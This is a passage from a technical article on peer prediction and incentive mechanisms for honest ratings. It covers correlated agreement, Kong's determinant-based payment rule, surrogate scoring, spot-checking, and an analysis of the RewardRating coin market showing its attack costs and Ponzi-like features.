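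Shnayder and colleagues checked these conditions on 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. Plain agreement with the penalty would have made honesty the best-paid strategy for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more than three. Under correlated agreement, honesty would never have paid less than another strategy, and it would have paid more than lumping grades together for about half the questions. These figures depend on the assumption that the students, who were not paid in either way, gave their real opinions.

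The course needs to know only which pairs of grades occur together more often than by chance. If it doesn't know this, it can split the essays at random into two halves and use the grades in each half to decide what counts as a match in the other. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy, and the number of essays needed for a given accuracy grows at most as the cube of the number of possible grades.

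### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why such rules work. They propose paying each student according to how much her grades reveal about another student's grades. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

$$I=\sum_{i,j}\Pr(i,j)\,\log\frac{\Pr(i,j)}{\Pr(i)\Pr(j)}.$$

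The mutual information between two students' grades is zero if the grades are independent. A student can't increase it by changing her grades, because doing so either relabels her opinions or loses some of the information in them. In the two-grade example, honest grades share 0.115 bits of information per essay. If Ann gives an A to half the essays she thinks deserve a B, the amount falls to 0.040 bits.

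Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also pays for mutual information, but measures it differently. With enough items, Kong and Schoenebeck can make honesty a dominant strategy rather than only an equilibrium. If at least one other student is honest, honesty also pays strictly more than any strategy except relabelling. In one family of their mechanisms, a student who starts to lie can't raise anyone's expected pay, so a group has no reason to agree on a lie.

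But the course has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of grades, and no formula applied to a fixed number of them gives the standard measure correctly on average. The errors can leave room for profitable lies. Yuqing Kong solves this problem in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* by using a measure that the course can estimate without bias. With two grades, her rule works as follows:

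1. Ann and Bob grade the same essays, which the course divides into two groups.
2. In each group, the course multiplies the number of essays to which both gave an A by the number to which both gave a B. It then subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement.
3. Ann's payment is the result for one group times the result for the other.

When there are more than two possible grades, the course puts the counts for each group in a square table, with a row for each of Ann's possible grades and a column for each of Bob's, and takes its determinant. In Kong's example, the determinants for the two groups are −6 and −4, so the payment is their product, 24. These students disagree more often than they agree, but the rule still pays them because they disagree consistently, which makes Ann's grades useful for predicting Bob's. The course doesn't need to know in advance whether their tastes are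 similar or opposite.

If Ann always gives an A, both results are zero. If she gives an A to half the essays she thinks deserve a B, the expected result in each group halves and her expected payment falls to a quarter. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, with the usual exception for relabelling, and no joint plan pays more than everyone being honest.

The proof assumes that the essays are independent and look alike beforehand, and that each student uses the same strategy for all of them. Correlated agreement doesn't need this last assumption if students see the essays in random order.

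### How many essays each student has to grade

Kong's rule requires at least twice as many essays as there are grades, which means four essays for two grades and ten for five. With so few essays, the payments depend heavily on luck. In the two-grade example with four essays, two honest students get nothing 92% of the time, gain one point 6% of the time and lose one point 2% of the time. The average payment is 0.038 points, so it would have to be about 105 times larger to make up for one point of effort per essay. With ten essays and five grades, the payment is zero unless both students use every grade exactly once in each group of five essays.

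Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that rules of this kind need at least four essays. The rules must never reward students for distorting their grades, however the students' opinions are related, and must pay nothing for unrelated grades. With three or fewer essays, any rule that meets both conditions always pays nothing on average. With four or five essays and two possible grades, Kong's measure is the only one that meets them, apart from changes in its scale. Others become possible with six essays.

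Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism needs only three essays because they assume that students who read carefully tend to agree. That assumption usually holds when students judge whether a proof is correct, but perhaps not when they judge poems.

Aznag and colleagues also reduce the role of luck. For two possible grades, they derive a version of Kong's rule whose payment doesn't depend on how the course orders the essays, and prove that this payment has the smallest possible variance for any fixed number of essays. If the number of essays can vary at random, another of their rules needs fewer than three on average, though sometimes many more.

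### Estimating how often the other grader is wrong

Surrogate scoring rules treat another student's grade as an error-prone copy of the grade a teacher would have given, and correct for the errors.

Suppose Ann states the probability that an essay deserves to pass. Let $S_1$ be her Brier penalty if it does and $S_0$ her penalty if it doesn't. The course can't tell which applies, but it knows that Bob fails a share $e_1$ of the essays that deserve to pass and passes a share $e_0$ of those that don't. It charges Ann

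$$\frac{(1-e_0)S_1-e_1S_0}{1-e_0-e_1}\ \text{ if Bob passes the essay,}\qquad \frac{(1-e_1)S_0-e_0S_1}{1-e_0-e_1}\ \text{ if he fails it.}$$

If she says 80%, her true penalty would be 0.08 for an essay that deserves to pass and 1.28 for one that doesn't. If Bob is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, the course gives her a penalty of −0.32 when he passes the essay and 1.68 when he fails it. For an essay that deserves to pass, this averages 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × 1.68 = 0.08, the same as her penalty under a teacher's grade. The average also matches for an essay that deserves to fail. She therefore has the same reason to be honest as if a teacher had graded everything, although individual penalties vary more.

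The course can estimate the error rates from how often one, two or three students pass the same essay. This requires many essays, students whose errors are independent, and error rates that don't change from essay to essay. The same frequencies would occur if students were usually wrong and all the true grades were reversed. To rule this out, the course needs one more fact, such as whether most essays deserve to pass.

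Researchers tested these rules on 14 datasets of human forecasts about events whose outcomes were known, so they could compare the surrogate scores with scores based on the actual outcomes. The results are evidence that surrogate scores can measure accuracy without the answers. Because the forecasters weren't paid by these rules, the tests don't establish that the rules make people honest.

### Students who care about letter grades

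A student whose scores become letter grades may care less about her average score than about staying above a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues show how this can undermine correlated agreement when there are only two essays. Suppose Ann and Bob grade both, and the course uses each essay once for the reward and once for the penalty. If Ann always gives an A, the rewards and penalties cancel and her score is zero. With the two-grade numbers above, honest grading gives her +1 with probability 24%, −1 with probability 4.5%, and zero otherwise. Honest grading has the higher average score, but if she only needs to avoid a negative score, always giving an A is safer.

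As described earlier, the course can fix this by turning scores into lottery tickets, but this adds more luck. When there are only two possible grades, Zhang and colleagues propose a less noisy method called enforced agreement. The course decides in advance how many A's each student should give, say five out of ten. If Ann gives eight, the course changes three of them at random to B's, then rewards her for each resulting grade that matches Bob's.

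If she gives ten A's without reading, the course changes five of them and she agrees with Bob about half the time. If she reads the essays and honestly gives five A's, she agrees with him about 70% of the time. Honesty is her best choice for any goal that rewards higher scores, provided Bob is honest and their opinions are positively correlated. A student who happens to receive eight good essays may still resent having her grades changed.

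### Whether the scores measure good grading

A rule can reward honesty on average and still be unfair to individual students. Suppose Carol is right about 90% of essays and Dan about 70%, and half of all essays deserve an A. Each grades five essays, and the course compares each grade with that of a different student who is right 80% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Carol scores higher than Dan only 52% of the time, and lower 30% of the time. Part of this noise comes from the penalty that makes it pointless to give everyone an A. If the course rewarded agreement alone, Carol would score lower only 22% of the time.

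Burrell and Schoenebeck, in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, found a similar conflict when they compared many mechanisms using simulated peer grading and real data. They use "measurement integrity" to mean how reliably the payments reflect the quality of each student's grading. The mechanisms with the highest measurement integrity were highly vulnerable to strategic grading. Adding a realistic statistical model of how students grade sometimes improved both measurement integrity and resistance to strategic grading.

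Zhang and colleagues compare mechanisms by sensitivity, the rate at which a student's expected score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of her score. They cite a proof that sensitivity and measurement integrity correspond one to one. Among the mechanisms that meet their stricter standard of honesty, enforced agreement was the most sensitive when there were two possible grades.

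If at least three students give informative grades and their errors are independent, Kong's rule ranks students by average payment in the same order as a comparison with the true grades would. But each student receives only one payment, and with a handful of essays that payment is mostly luck.

The ranking method of Chen and colleagues gets more information from a few essays, since ranking five essays compares ten pairs. In tests on simulated rankings and real rankings of sushi, it was the most sensitive of the methods they compared. It also works when students list only the best few essays, and when students differ in ability.

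Students may not like ranking, however. Olckers and Walsh (2024) report in *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* that students in one peer-grading system were uneasy about it because a ranking can't show whether two essays are nearly equal or far apart.

### Grading by length instead of quality

Students could also plan to rank essays alphabetically by title, which would make them agree about every pair. Chen and colleagues prove that no joint strategy pays more than honesty, but their proof assumes that students don't use such plans.

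Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem affects peer prediction in general. A student can see at a glance how long an essay is, and she knows other students can too. Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and everyone gives long essays an A and short ones a B. Students then always agree about the same essay, and their grades for different essays match half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they score 0.5, compared with 0.195 when they read and grade honestly. The penalty can't prevent this because it removes only the agreement that doesn't depend on the essay.

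Mutual information doesn't help either, because length is information that students share. With four essays, Kong's rule pays an average of 0.25 for grading by length and 0.038 for grading honestly. Her proof that honesty is dominant assumes that students' grades depend only on their opinions of the essays. If everyone else is grading by length, Ann does best to grade by length too.

One person with two accounts can coordinate their grades without relying on any feature of the essays. If both accounts receive the same essays, he can toss a coin for each essay, submit the same grade from both accounts, and score 0.5. Random assignment in a large course makes this unlikely to work unless he has many accounts.

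### Checking some essays instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend having a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random sample of the essays. The course pays a student for agreeing with the assistant on those and pays a flat amount for the rest. If reading costs her $c$, and $y_h$ and $y_l$ are her expected payments on a checked essay for honest grading and for her best strategy without reading, the course has to check a share of at least

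$$p=\frac{c}{y_h-y_l}.$$

Other students' grades don't appear in this formula, so at any higher share honesty is best for her whatever they do.

The course needs to check more essays if it uses peer prediction for the others than if it gives a flat amount for them. Suppose it uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, multiplies every score by 20, and applies the same formula to the assistant's grades, which agree with students' honest grades as often as Bob's agree with Ann's. Reading an essay takes effort worth one point. On a checked essay, a student expects 3.9 points for grading honestly and nothing for grading by length, so with a flat amount for the rest, the course has to check about 26% of the essays.

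When peer prediction scores the essays that the course doesn't check, students who all grade by length get 10 points for each of those essays. Honest students get 3.9 points for every essay, checked or not, or 2.9 after subtracting 1 point for the effort of reading. Honest students therefore do better only if the course checks at least 71% of the essays. A student who reads while everyone else grades by length is still worse off for reading unless the course checks at least 79%. Multiplying all the scores by a larger number can bring the share of essays that must be checked close to zero with flat pay, but never below 61% with peer prediction.

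Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction never reduces the checking needed for any mechanism they knew of that doesn't require knowing the prior. Their proof assumes that everyone sees the same easily observed feature and that this feature divides the essays evenly among the grades. They also report that checks with flat pay worked well over three years in a large class.

Dasgupta and Ghosh reached almost the opposite conclusion. They argued that checking enough work to motivate people would be very wasteful, and proved that under their rule even a tiny chance of meeting a trusted grader makes honesty essentially the only equilibrium. Both results can be right because they make different assumptions. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, students who don't read the essays have nothing to coordinate on, so they earn zero, and a small incentive to be honest is enough. If students can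 all see an essay's length, that incentive has to outweigh the 10 points they get by grading on length.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that students are tempted to grade on an easy-to-spot feature only if it produces more correlation than honest opinions do. If 5% of essays have no references and students grade on that alone, they score 0.095, less than the 0.195 they would score for honest grading. But students who plan ahead can choose a better feature, such as whether the title has an odd number of letters, and would then score about 0.5.

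In their later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) concede that students in a large class may not settle on one feature to grade by. But they suggest that students could still reach similar grades by combining several features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary. This seems the more realistic danger, since a student who skims an essay will notice these things without conspiring with anyone.

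Other researchers have tried to keep peer prediction while dealing with features that take little effort to judge. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that students who read carefully also know what those who skim will think. Luca de Alfaro and colleagues arrange students in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and each layer below is scored against the one above it. If the checks on the top layer are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium, though every student has to know which layer she is in.

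The comparison also leaves out the cost of the payments. Points in a course are free to give, but a company that pays its raters in cash would care about the total paid as well as the number of checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown left that case open, and suggested that a center could make fewer checks by choosing which items to check after seeing the reports. Three essays with identical grades from every student might deserve a closer look than three with the usual mix of grades.

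Checks are also useful when students have other reasons to lie. Olckers and Walsh describe research in which employees gave lower grades to coworkers they were competing with for promotion. If a course is graded on a curve, Ann gains by marking down Bob's essay, and the payment for honesty has to outweigh that gain. The instructor can remove this motive by dividing the class into two groups with separate curves and having each group grade the other's essays.

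## RewardRating: buying and reselling coins in a star rating

In the betting markets described earlier, raters all trade at the same time, and the center settles the bets after everyone has answered. On a review site, people arrive one at a time, read the earlier ratings and add their own. Vakilinia, Faizian and Khalili proposed a market for this setting in *RewardRating* (2021) and revised it in a journal version (2022). A rater buys a stake in the number of stars she gives and earns money when later raters give similar ratings.

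In the paper's example, Alice thinks a restaurant with a three-star average deserves five stars, so she invests in a five-star rating. If later raters also rate it above three, she receives part of what they pay. The center doesn't need to know the prior, and nobody has to state a prediction.

RewardRating has to be funded entirely by its raters, and it has to reward honest raters while making fake ratings more expensive. It meets the first requirement almost exactly, but the second only in part.

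### The rules and an example

To give a restaurant $j$ stars, a rater buys a $j$-star coin from the center for a fixed price $\alpha$. She can sell it back at any time for a lower fixed price $\beta$, and her rating then stops counting. The difference, $\gamma=\alpha-\beta$, is a fee that the center divides among people who already hold coins. In one illustration, a coin costs $1 and resells for $0.90, so the fee is 10 cents.

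If raters hold $x_j$ coins at level $j$, the restaurant's average rating is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sum_j j\,x_j}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

Someone who buys five coins therefore counts five times.

When a rater buys a new $j$-star coin, only holders on the same side of the average share her fee. The eligible levels are

$$W_j=\begin{cases}\{w: w>\sigma\} & \text{if } j>\sigma,\\ \{w: w<\sigma\} & \text{if } j<\sigma,\\ \text{all levels} & \text{if } j=\sigma.\end{cases}$$

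Each existing coin at an eligible level $w$ earns

$$p_w=\gamma\,\frac{f(w,j)}{\sum_{q\in W_j}x_q\,f(q,j)},$$

where $f$ gets smaller as the distance between $w$ and $j$ grows. Vakilinia and colleagues suggest two such functions. The first, $f(w,j)=2^{-(|w-j|+1)}$, halves a coin's share for each star of distance. The second, $1/(2+|w-j|)$, favors close ratings less strongly.

The rule about sides is RewardRating's defense against fake ratings. If an owner buys 5-star coins for his own restaurant, he pushes the average up. Honest raters who disagree will then buy coins below the average, and he gets none of their fees.

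In the paper's worked example, a coin costs $2 and resells for $1, so the fee is $1. Raters hold four 1-star coins, four 2-star coins, two 3-star coins and one 4-star coin, which gives an average of 22/11 = 2.00. The restaurant's owner then buys a 5-star coin, which raises the average to 27/12 = 2.25. Holders of the 3- and 4-star coins share his fee. With the first function, $f$ is 1/8 at three stars and 1/4 at four, so the denominator is 2 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/4 = 1/2. The 4-star coin earns $0.50 and each 3-star coin earns $0.25.

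Next, another rater buys a 2-star coin. The new coin is below the average, so holders of 1- and 2-star coins share the fee. The denominator is 4 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/2 = 3, so each 2-star coin receives a sixth of a dollar and each 1-star coin a twelfth. The center rounds these amounts down to whole cents and keeps the remainder. The average falls to 29/13, or about 2.23.

| Level | Coins at the start | Earned per coin when the 5-star coin sells | Earned per coin when the 2-star coin sells |
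|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 4 | 0 | $0.08 |
| 2 stars | 4 | 0 | $0.16 |
| 3 stars | 2 | $0.25 | 0 |
| 4 stars | 1 | $0.50 | 0 |
| 5 stars | 0 | no coins yet | 0 |
| Total paid | | $1.00 | $0.96 |

The center keeps the last $0.04. (Both versions of the paper print $0.02.)

Dividing holders at the average can have odd results. If a restaurant's average is 4.5, the fee from a new 4-star coin goes to holders at four stars and below, including people who gave it one star. People who gave it five stars get nothing, even though they were closer to the new rating than the one-star raters were.

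### Why the books balance

The proof of budget balance takes one line. When someone buys a $j$-star coin, the payments to all eligible coins add up to

$$\sum_{w\in W_j}x_w\,p_w=\gamma\,\frac{\sum_{w\in W_j}x_w f(w,j)}{\sum_{q\in W_j}x_q f(q,j)}=\gamma.$$

The center therefore pays out exactly the fee and sets aside the remaining $\beta$. If it has sold $M$ coins and bought back $K$, it holds $(M-K)\beta$. That is just enough to buy back the rest, so it can't run out of money however many raters sell at once.

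The formula fails when nobody holds an eligible coin. Vakilinia and colleagues let the center keep the fee on a restaurant's first coin, but the problem can come up later too. If a restaurant has a hundred 1-star coins and no others, someone who buys a 5-star coin pays a fee that nobody is eligible to receive. This happens only while all the coins are at one level, because otherwise there are coins on both sides of the average. The simplest solution is for the center to keep that fee too, though raters then get back slightly less than they pay in.

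### Does honesty pay?

Vakilinia and colleagues call RewardRating incentive-compatible, but they use the term loosely, to mean that the system rewards honest raters and costs attackers money. Their argument divides raters into three groups:

- Honest raters profit as long as other honest raters keep arriving and buying similar coins.
- Attackers have to pay for their coins, and honest raters then buy on the other side of the average.
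- Strategic raters buy whichever coin they expect to earn the most, which will be the honest one as long as honesty pays best.

The last point assumes what it should prove. The 2021 version claims incentive compatibility without conditions. The journal version adds the condition that honest raters keep taking part, and acknowledges that those whose ratings are closest to the future majority earn more. Neither version specifies what raters observe or what they believe about one another, so neither can show that honesty is an equilibrium. Even the "honest" rater in the worked example buys a 2-star coin because she predicts that the average will fall, and the paper does not say what she thought of the restaurant.

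The restaurant from the peer-prediction example can supply the missing beliefs. A diner there expects the next diner to have a good meal with probability 71% after a good meal of her own, and 54% after a bad one. Suppose that later diners honestly buy a 5-star coin after a good meal and a 1-star coin after a bad one. If there are $N$ coins and a share $s$ of them are 5-star coins, a diner who puts the next diner's chance of a good meal at $p$ expects to earn about

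$$\frac{p\,\gamma}{sN}\ \text{ from a 5-star coin},\qquad \frac{(1-p)\,\gamma}{(1-s)N}\ \text{ from a 1-star coin}$$

when the next diner buys. The 5-star coin is better if $p$ is greater than $s$. In other words, she should buy the coin that she expects to become more common than it is now.

This calculation, which is not in the paper, partly supports its claim. If between 54% and 71% of the coins are 5-star coins, a diner does best by being honest. After a bad meal, buying a 1-star coin pays best even though she expects the next diner to be happy, because few people would share the fee if the next diner had a bad meal too. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) use the same principle in a mechanism that pays a rater more for matching another report if that report has been rare so far. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this mechanism if the published ratings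 are close to what raters expected beforehand, and if seeing something always raises a rater's estimate of how common it is by a larger factor than it raises her estimate of anything else.

In RewardRating, the mix of coins may be far from the mix of ratings that raters expect, especially early on. Suppose the restaurant has only two 5-star coins and three 1-star coins. A diner who has just had a bad meal could buy a 5-star coin, which would be one of three 5-star coins, and expect 0.54/3 = 0.18 of the next diner's fee. A 1-star coin would be one of four, so she could expect only 0.46/4, or about 0.12. She therefore does better by giving five stars despite the bad meal. If the owner has bought enough 5-star coins to make up 90% of the total, a diner who has just had a good meal does better by giving one star. Her false rating would bring the average closer to the truth.

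With more than two levels, a rater can lose by being honest even when the coins match everyone's expectations. Suppose a restaurant has fifty 5-star coins, ten 4-star coins and forty 1-star coins, and later raters will buy coins in the same proportions. The average is 3.3. Under the first sharing function, each coin can expect to earn the following from the next rater:

| Level | Coins | Expected share of the next fee |
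|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 50 | 1.05% |
| 4 stars | 10 | 0.74% |
| 1 star | 40 | 1.00% |

A diner who thinks the restaurant deserves four stars therefore earns about 42% more by giving it five. Her own experience might persuade her that 4-star ratings will become more common, but if she still expects half of later raters to give five stars, she would earn more by being honest only if she expected more than about 32% of them to give four. The 1-star raters are in the minority but do almost as well as the 5-star raters, because there is no larger group on their side of the average. In this case, honest raters with moderate opinions therefore earn less than those with extreme ones under RewardRating.

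Strategic raters have another reason to lie if they expect an attack. Someone who thinks the owner is about to buy hundreds of 5-star coins can buy one first and collect part of his fees. Vakilinia and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it makes the attack more expensive, because the owner no longer gets those fees. But the strategic rater's coin also raises the average, so the owner needs to buy one fewer.

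### Raters cannot profit as a group

RewardRating also gives raters little financial reason to join. Suppose the center sells $M$ coins and eventually buys them all back. Raters pay $M\alpha$ for the coins and receive $M\beta$ when they sell them. They also receive at most $(M-1)\gamma$ in fees, because nobody can share the fee on the first coin. Since $\alpha=\beta+\gamma$, raters as a group lose at least $\gamma$.

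Their gains and losses depend mostly on when they buy. Suppose 100 people buy 5-star coins one after another at $1 each, nobody buys any other coin, and they all sell at the end for $0.90. The second buyer's 10-cent fee goes to the first, the first two share the third buyer's fee, and so on. The $n$-th buyer receives

$$\gamma\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n+1}+\dots+\frac1{99}\right).$$

| Buyer | Fees received | Gain or loss after paying her own fee |
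|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52 cents | +42 cents |
| 10th | 23 cents | +13 cents |
| 37th | 10 cents | about 0 |
| 50th | 7 cents | −3 cents |
| 100th | 0 | −10 cents |

The first 37 buyers profit, though the 37th gains only a fraction of a cent, and the other 63 lose money. A buyer recovers her fee only once there are about 2.7 times as many coins as when she bought hers. For the tenth buyer to break even, for example, the center has to sell 27 coins. When raters buy coins on both sides of the average, each side has to grow by about the same factor before its latest buyer breaks even.

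The last buyer always loses the whole fee. If she knew that nobody would come after her, she wouldn't buy a coin for profit. The buyer before her would then be the last, and so on back to the first. Real raters don't know how many people will follow them, but that doesn't solve the problem.

Let $G_i$ be rater $i$'s total gain. If anyone buys a coin, $\sum_i G_i\le-\gamma$. Suppose finitely many possible raters share a prior, and each buys only if she doesn't expect to lose money, given everything she knows at the time. Then $E[G_i]\ge 0$ for every rater, so the expected total can't be negative. But the expected total is negative if there is any chance that someone will buy, so nobody buys.

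### The no-trade theorem

This simple argument is related to a famous result in economics. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider traders who do not seek risk, have already shared their risks as well as they can, and agree on how to interpret new information. The traders then receive private information and may trade again. Milgrom and Stokey prove that if it is common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable, everyone must be indifferent between making that trade and not trading.

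Their example is a bet in which Ann wins a dollar from Bob or Bob wins a dollar from Ann. The names are added here, but the numbers are theirs. There are five possible clues to who will win:

| Clue | Probability of this clue and Ann winning | Probability of this clue and Bob winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can't tell clue 1 from clue 2, or clue 3 from clue 4. Bob can't tell clue 2 from clue 3, or clue 4 from clue 5. If the clue is 3, Ann knows it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows it is 2 or 3. Based on what they know, each has a two-thirds chance of winning, so both want to bet.

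But Ann should consider when Bob would agree. He would refuse if he saw clue 1, because he would probably lose. So if Ann knows the clue is 1 or 2 and Bob agrees, it must be 2, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse if he knows it is 4 or 5, because Ann would refuse if she saw clue 5. Therefore, if Ann knows the clue is 3 or 4 and Bob agrees, it must be 3, and her chance of winning is only 50%. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she should refuse then too.

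In RewardRating, unlike in this bet, the center sells a coin to anyone who wants one, so a buyer doesn't need another rater to agree. But she can profit only if enough later raters pay fees to her, and they will want to profit from the raters after them. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, studied this kind of chain in a stock market. Traders might pay more for a stock than it is worth to them if they plan to sell it to someone else in time. Tirole showed that a finite number of fully rational traders can't all carry out such plans.

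Tirole also listed reasons people might still trade for gain. They might enjoy risk, start from different priors, use the market as insurance, or trade with people who are irrational or don't care about the price. According to *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025), Geanakoplos (1989) showed that people who process information incorrectly can trade even if they share a prior.

In RewardRating, the people least likely to care about the price are diners who will pay 10 cents to express an opinion and owners who want better ratings. Anyone who buys coins to make money has to profit from these two groups or from other people's mistakes. This may work on a small scale, since diners already review restaurants for free. But when the owner of a bad restaurant buys coins to raise its rating, his fees go to people who hold coins on the same side of the average as his, so a diner who gave the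 restaurant one star earns nothing.

A center willing to lose money can avoid the problem. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) makes this point about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. If the party running the market expects to lose money, the traders can expect to gain. Baillon's market for ratings relies on the same kind of subsidy. In peer prediction without a subsidy, raters fund one another's scores, which at least lets them break even on average.

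### How many coins an attacker needs

Vakilinia and colleagues consider a restaurant that has only honest 1-star coins and an attacker who buys 5-star coins to raise its average rating. They plot the attacker's cost for 100, 200 and 500 honest coins, and conclude that it grows exponentially with the average the attacker wants.

They don't give a formula for the curve, but it follows from the definition of the average. If there are $N$ honest 1-star coins and the attacker buys $m$ 5-star coins, then

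$$\sigma=\frac{N+5m}{N+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{N(\sigma-1)}{5-\sigma}.$$

| Average he wants | Coins he needs against 100 honest coins |
|---|---|
| 2 stars | 34 |
| 3 stars | 100 |
| 4 stars | 300 |
| 4.5 stars | 700 |
| 4.9 stars | 3,900 |

The number grows without limit as the average approaches five stars, because 5-star coins can never completely cancel a 1-star coin. An exponential curve would reach a finite number at five stars. The curve may look exponential because the number roughly triples with each extra star between two and four.

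The number of coins an attacker needs to reach a given target is proportional to the number of honest coins, so doubling the number of honest raters doubles the cost of the attack. The same formula applies to a free rating site, where an attacker would need 300 fake ratings to outweigh 100 honest ones. RewardRating only adds a price for each fake rating, and that price is much lower than it looks.

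### How an attacker gets his fees back

Suppose the attacker buys the 300 coins at $1 each to reach an average of four stars. When he buys the first coin, nobody holds a coin above the average, so the center keeps his 10-cent fee. After that, he holds every coin above the average, so he gets back the whole fee on each coin he buys.

He pays $300 in total, receives $29.90 in fees, and can sell his coins for $270, so the attack costs him 10 cents. It would cost the same if he bought 3,000 coins. Vakilinia and colleagues don't discuss this rebate.

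He does have to leave $270 in the system for as long as he wants the higher rating, because selling the coins would lower it again. If he could otherwise earn 5% a year on that money, keeping the rating for a year costs him $13.50. To stay at four stars, he also has to buy three more coins for each new 1-star coin. If the attacker has no honest raters on his side, a higher fee doesn't deter him. At a fixed price of $1 per coin, a higher fee even makes the attack cheaper, because he gets the fee back at once and has to leave only the resale price in the system.

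Honest raters on his side take some of his fees. If $h$ of them already hold 5-star coins when he buys $m$ more, he loses

$$\gamma\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{h}{h+k}\approx\gamma\,h\ln\!\left(1+\frac mh\right).$$

With ten honest 5-star coins and a hundred honest 1-star coins, he needs 290 coins to reach four stars. He pays $29 in fees, of which $3.45 goes to the honest 5-star raters and the other 88% comes back to him.

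He may even make a profit. At that point he holds 290 of the 300 coins at five stars, so when a satisfied diner buys a 5-star coin, he collects nearly all of the fee. He recovers his $3.45 after 38 such diners and profits from any later ones. The 2021 paper's argument that attackers gain nothing from honest raters, because honest raters buy on the other side of the average, is true only if nobody honestly likes the restaurant.

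Other reputation systems have a similar weakness. *A Puff of Steem* (2018) analyzes Steemit, a website where users' votes rank posts, and concludes that voting for one's own posts is profitable and may make the ranking worse. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers online services that AI programs pay automatically. If a site ranks these services by how much customers spend, a seller can raise his rank by paying himself from other accounts, losing only the transaction fees.

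Ramji and colleagues therefore count a payment to an unfamiliar seller only if the customer who made it has also paid a seller that the buyer already uses. Their stricter formulas also consider the size of both payments. An attacker then has to spend money at a business he doesn't own. In tests using payment records from 813 buyers, manipulating one of their ratings cost about 20% of what the buyer had spent, compared with 0.9% for a ranking that only counts shared customers.

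RewardRating has no such outside payment. If the center kept every fee, the attacker would lose $30 on the 300 coins, but there would be no money to reward honest raters. If the center gave the fees to holders on the other side of the average, the attacker would still lose the money, but raters would earn money when later raters disagreed with them.

### Ponzi risk and charging the business

Vakilinia and colleagues acknowledge several limits. People who don't want to invest money can't rate, so the average may not represent all customers. As more people hold coins, each holder earns less from a new coin, and investors may prefer other markets. The system also can't prevent fake ratings by itself, so it needs identity checks. If a site allows one rating per person, it should let each person buy only one coin.

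If it worked, such a limit would stop the attacker from paying fees to himself. But their model assumes that one person can rate under many names, which is the problem they set out to solve.

The journal version adds a warning that RewardRating could turn into a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors' profits come from later investors' money. Galletta and Pinelli (2023), in *Explainable Ponzi Schemes Detection on Ethereum*, use four criteria to recognise such schemes among programs that handle money on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform:

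1. The program distributes money to its investors.
2. It receives money only from investors.
3. Each investor profits if enough others join later.
4. The later someone joins, the more likely she is to lose money.

RewardRating without outside funding meets all four. A real Ponzi scheme promises high returns, and late investors can lose everything when too few people join and it collapses. A RewardRating buyer can always sell her coin back, so at the prices above she can lose no more than 10 cents, but her chance of a profit depends on new buyers, as it does in a Ponzi scheme. *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (Bartoletti, Carta and colleagues, 2017) identified 191 schemes and examined the gains and losses in the ten busiest. In many of these, a few users gained a lot and most lost money.

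The cryptocurrency PoWHCoin had nearly the same rules, and its makers called it a "Self-Sustaining Pyramid Scheme", according to Product Hunt's *PoWHCoin* (2018). Existing holders received 10% of each purchase, and anyone could sell tokens back for 90% of their current value. RewardRating divides the money in the same way when a $1 coin resells for $0.90. The main differences are that PoWHCoin's price rose with each purchase, and that its holders earned money from every new buyer, not just those on their side of an average.

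To keep coins attractive, Vakilinia and colleagues propose capping the total profit on each one. Once all the available coins are sold, the center would buy back the oldest coin at a level whenever someone wanted to buy a new one at that level. The average would count the coins sold during a recent period, so it would respond faster when a restaurant changed.

Raters can't profit from a cap alone, however. Suppose 100 people hold 5-star coins, only they share the fees from new buyers, and each new buyer replaces the oldest holder. A buyer pays $1, which includes a $0.10 fee. She then receives a hundredth of the fee from each of the next 100 buyers, or $0.10 in total, and sells her coin for $0.90, so she breaks even.

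Vakilinia and colleagues would therefore charge the rated business. If the site wanted each rater to make 5 cents, a restaurant with 1,000 ratings a year would pay $50. All raters could then expect to profit, so the no-trade argument would no longer apply. But they would receive more than they paid in, so the system would not be budget-balanced and would break the paper's own requirement that raters fund everything. The accounts would balance only if they included the restaurant, which might not have chosen to take part.

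In RewardRating, the business supplies the money because an owner could otherwise earn a subsidy by faking his own ratings. When he pays for it himself, his fake raters can only win back his own money. But a rival restaurant owner who could buy 1-star coins under many names would damage his competitor and collect the profits from him as well. The remedy therefore depends on limiting each person to one coin, and a site that could enforce that limit would be much harder to flood with fake ratings even if ratings were free.

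## Paying raters from the revenue an item later earns

RewardRating takes all its money from raters, so as a group they can only lose. A shop can pay raters from its sales revenue instead, and it can check their ratings against which items sell. If it gives part of an item's revenue to the people who recommended the item early, they profit by finding things that customers will buy.

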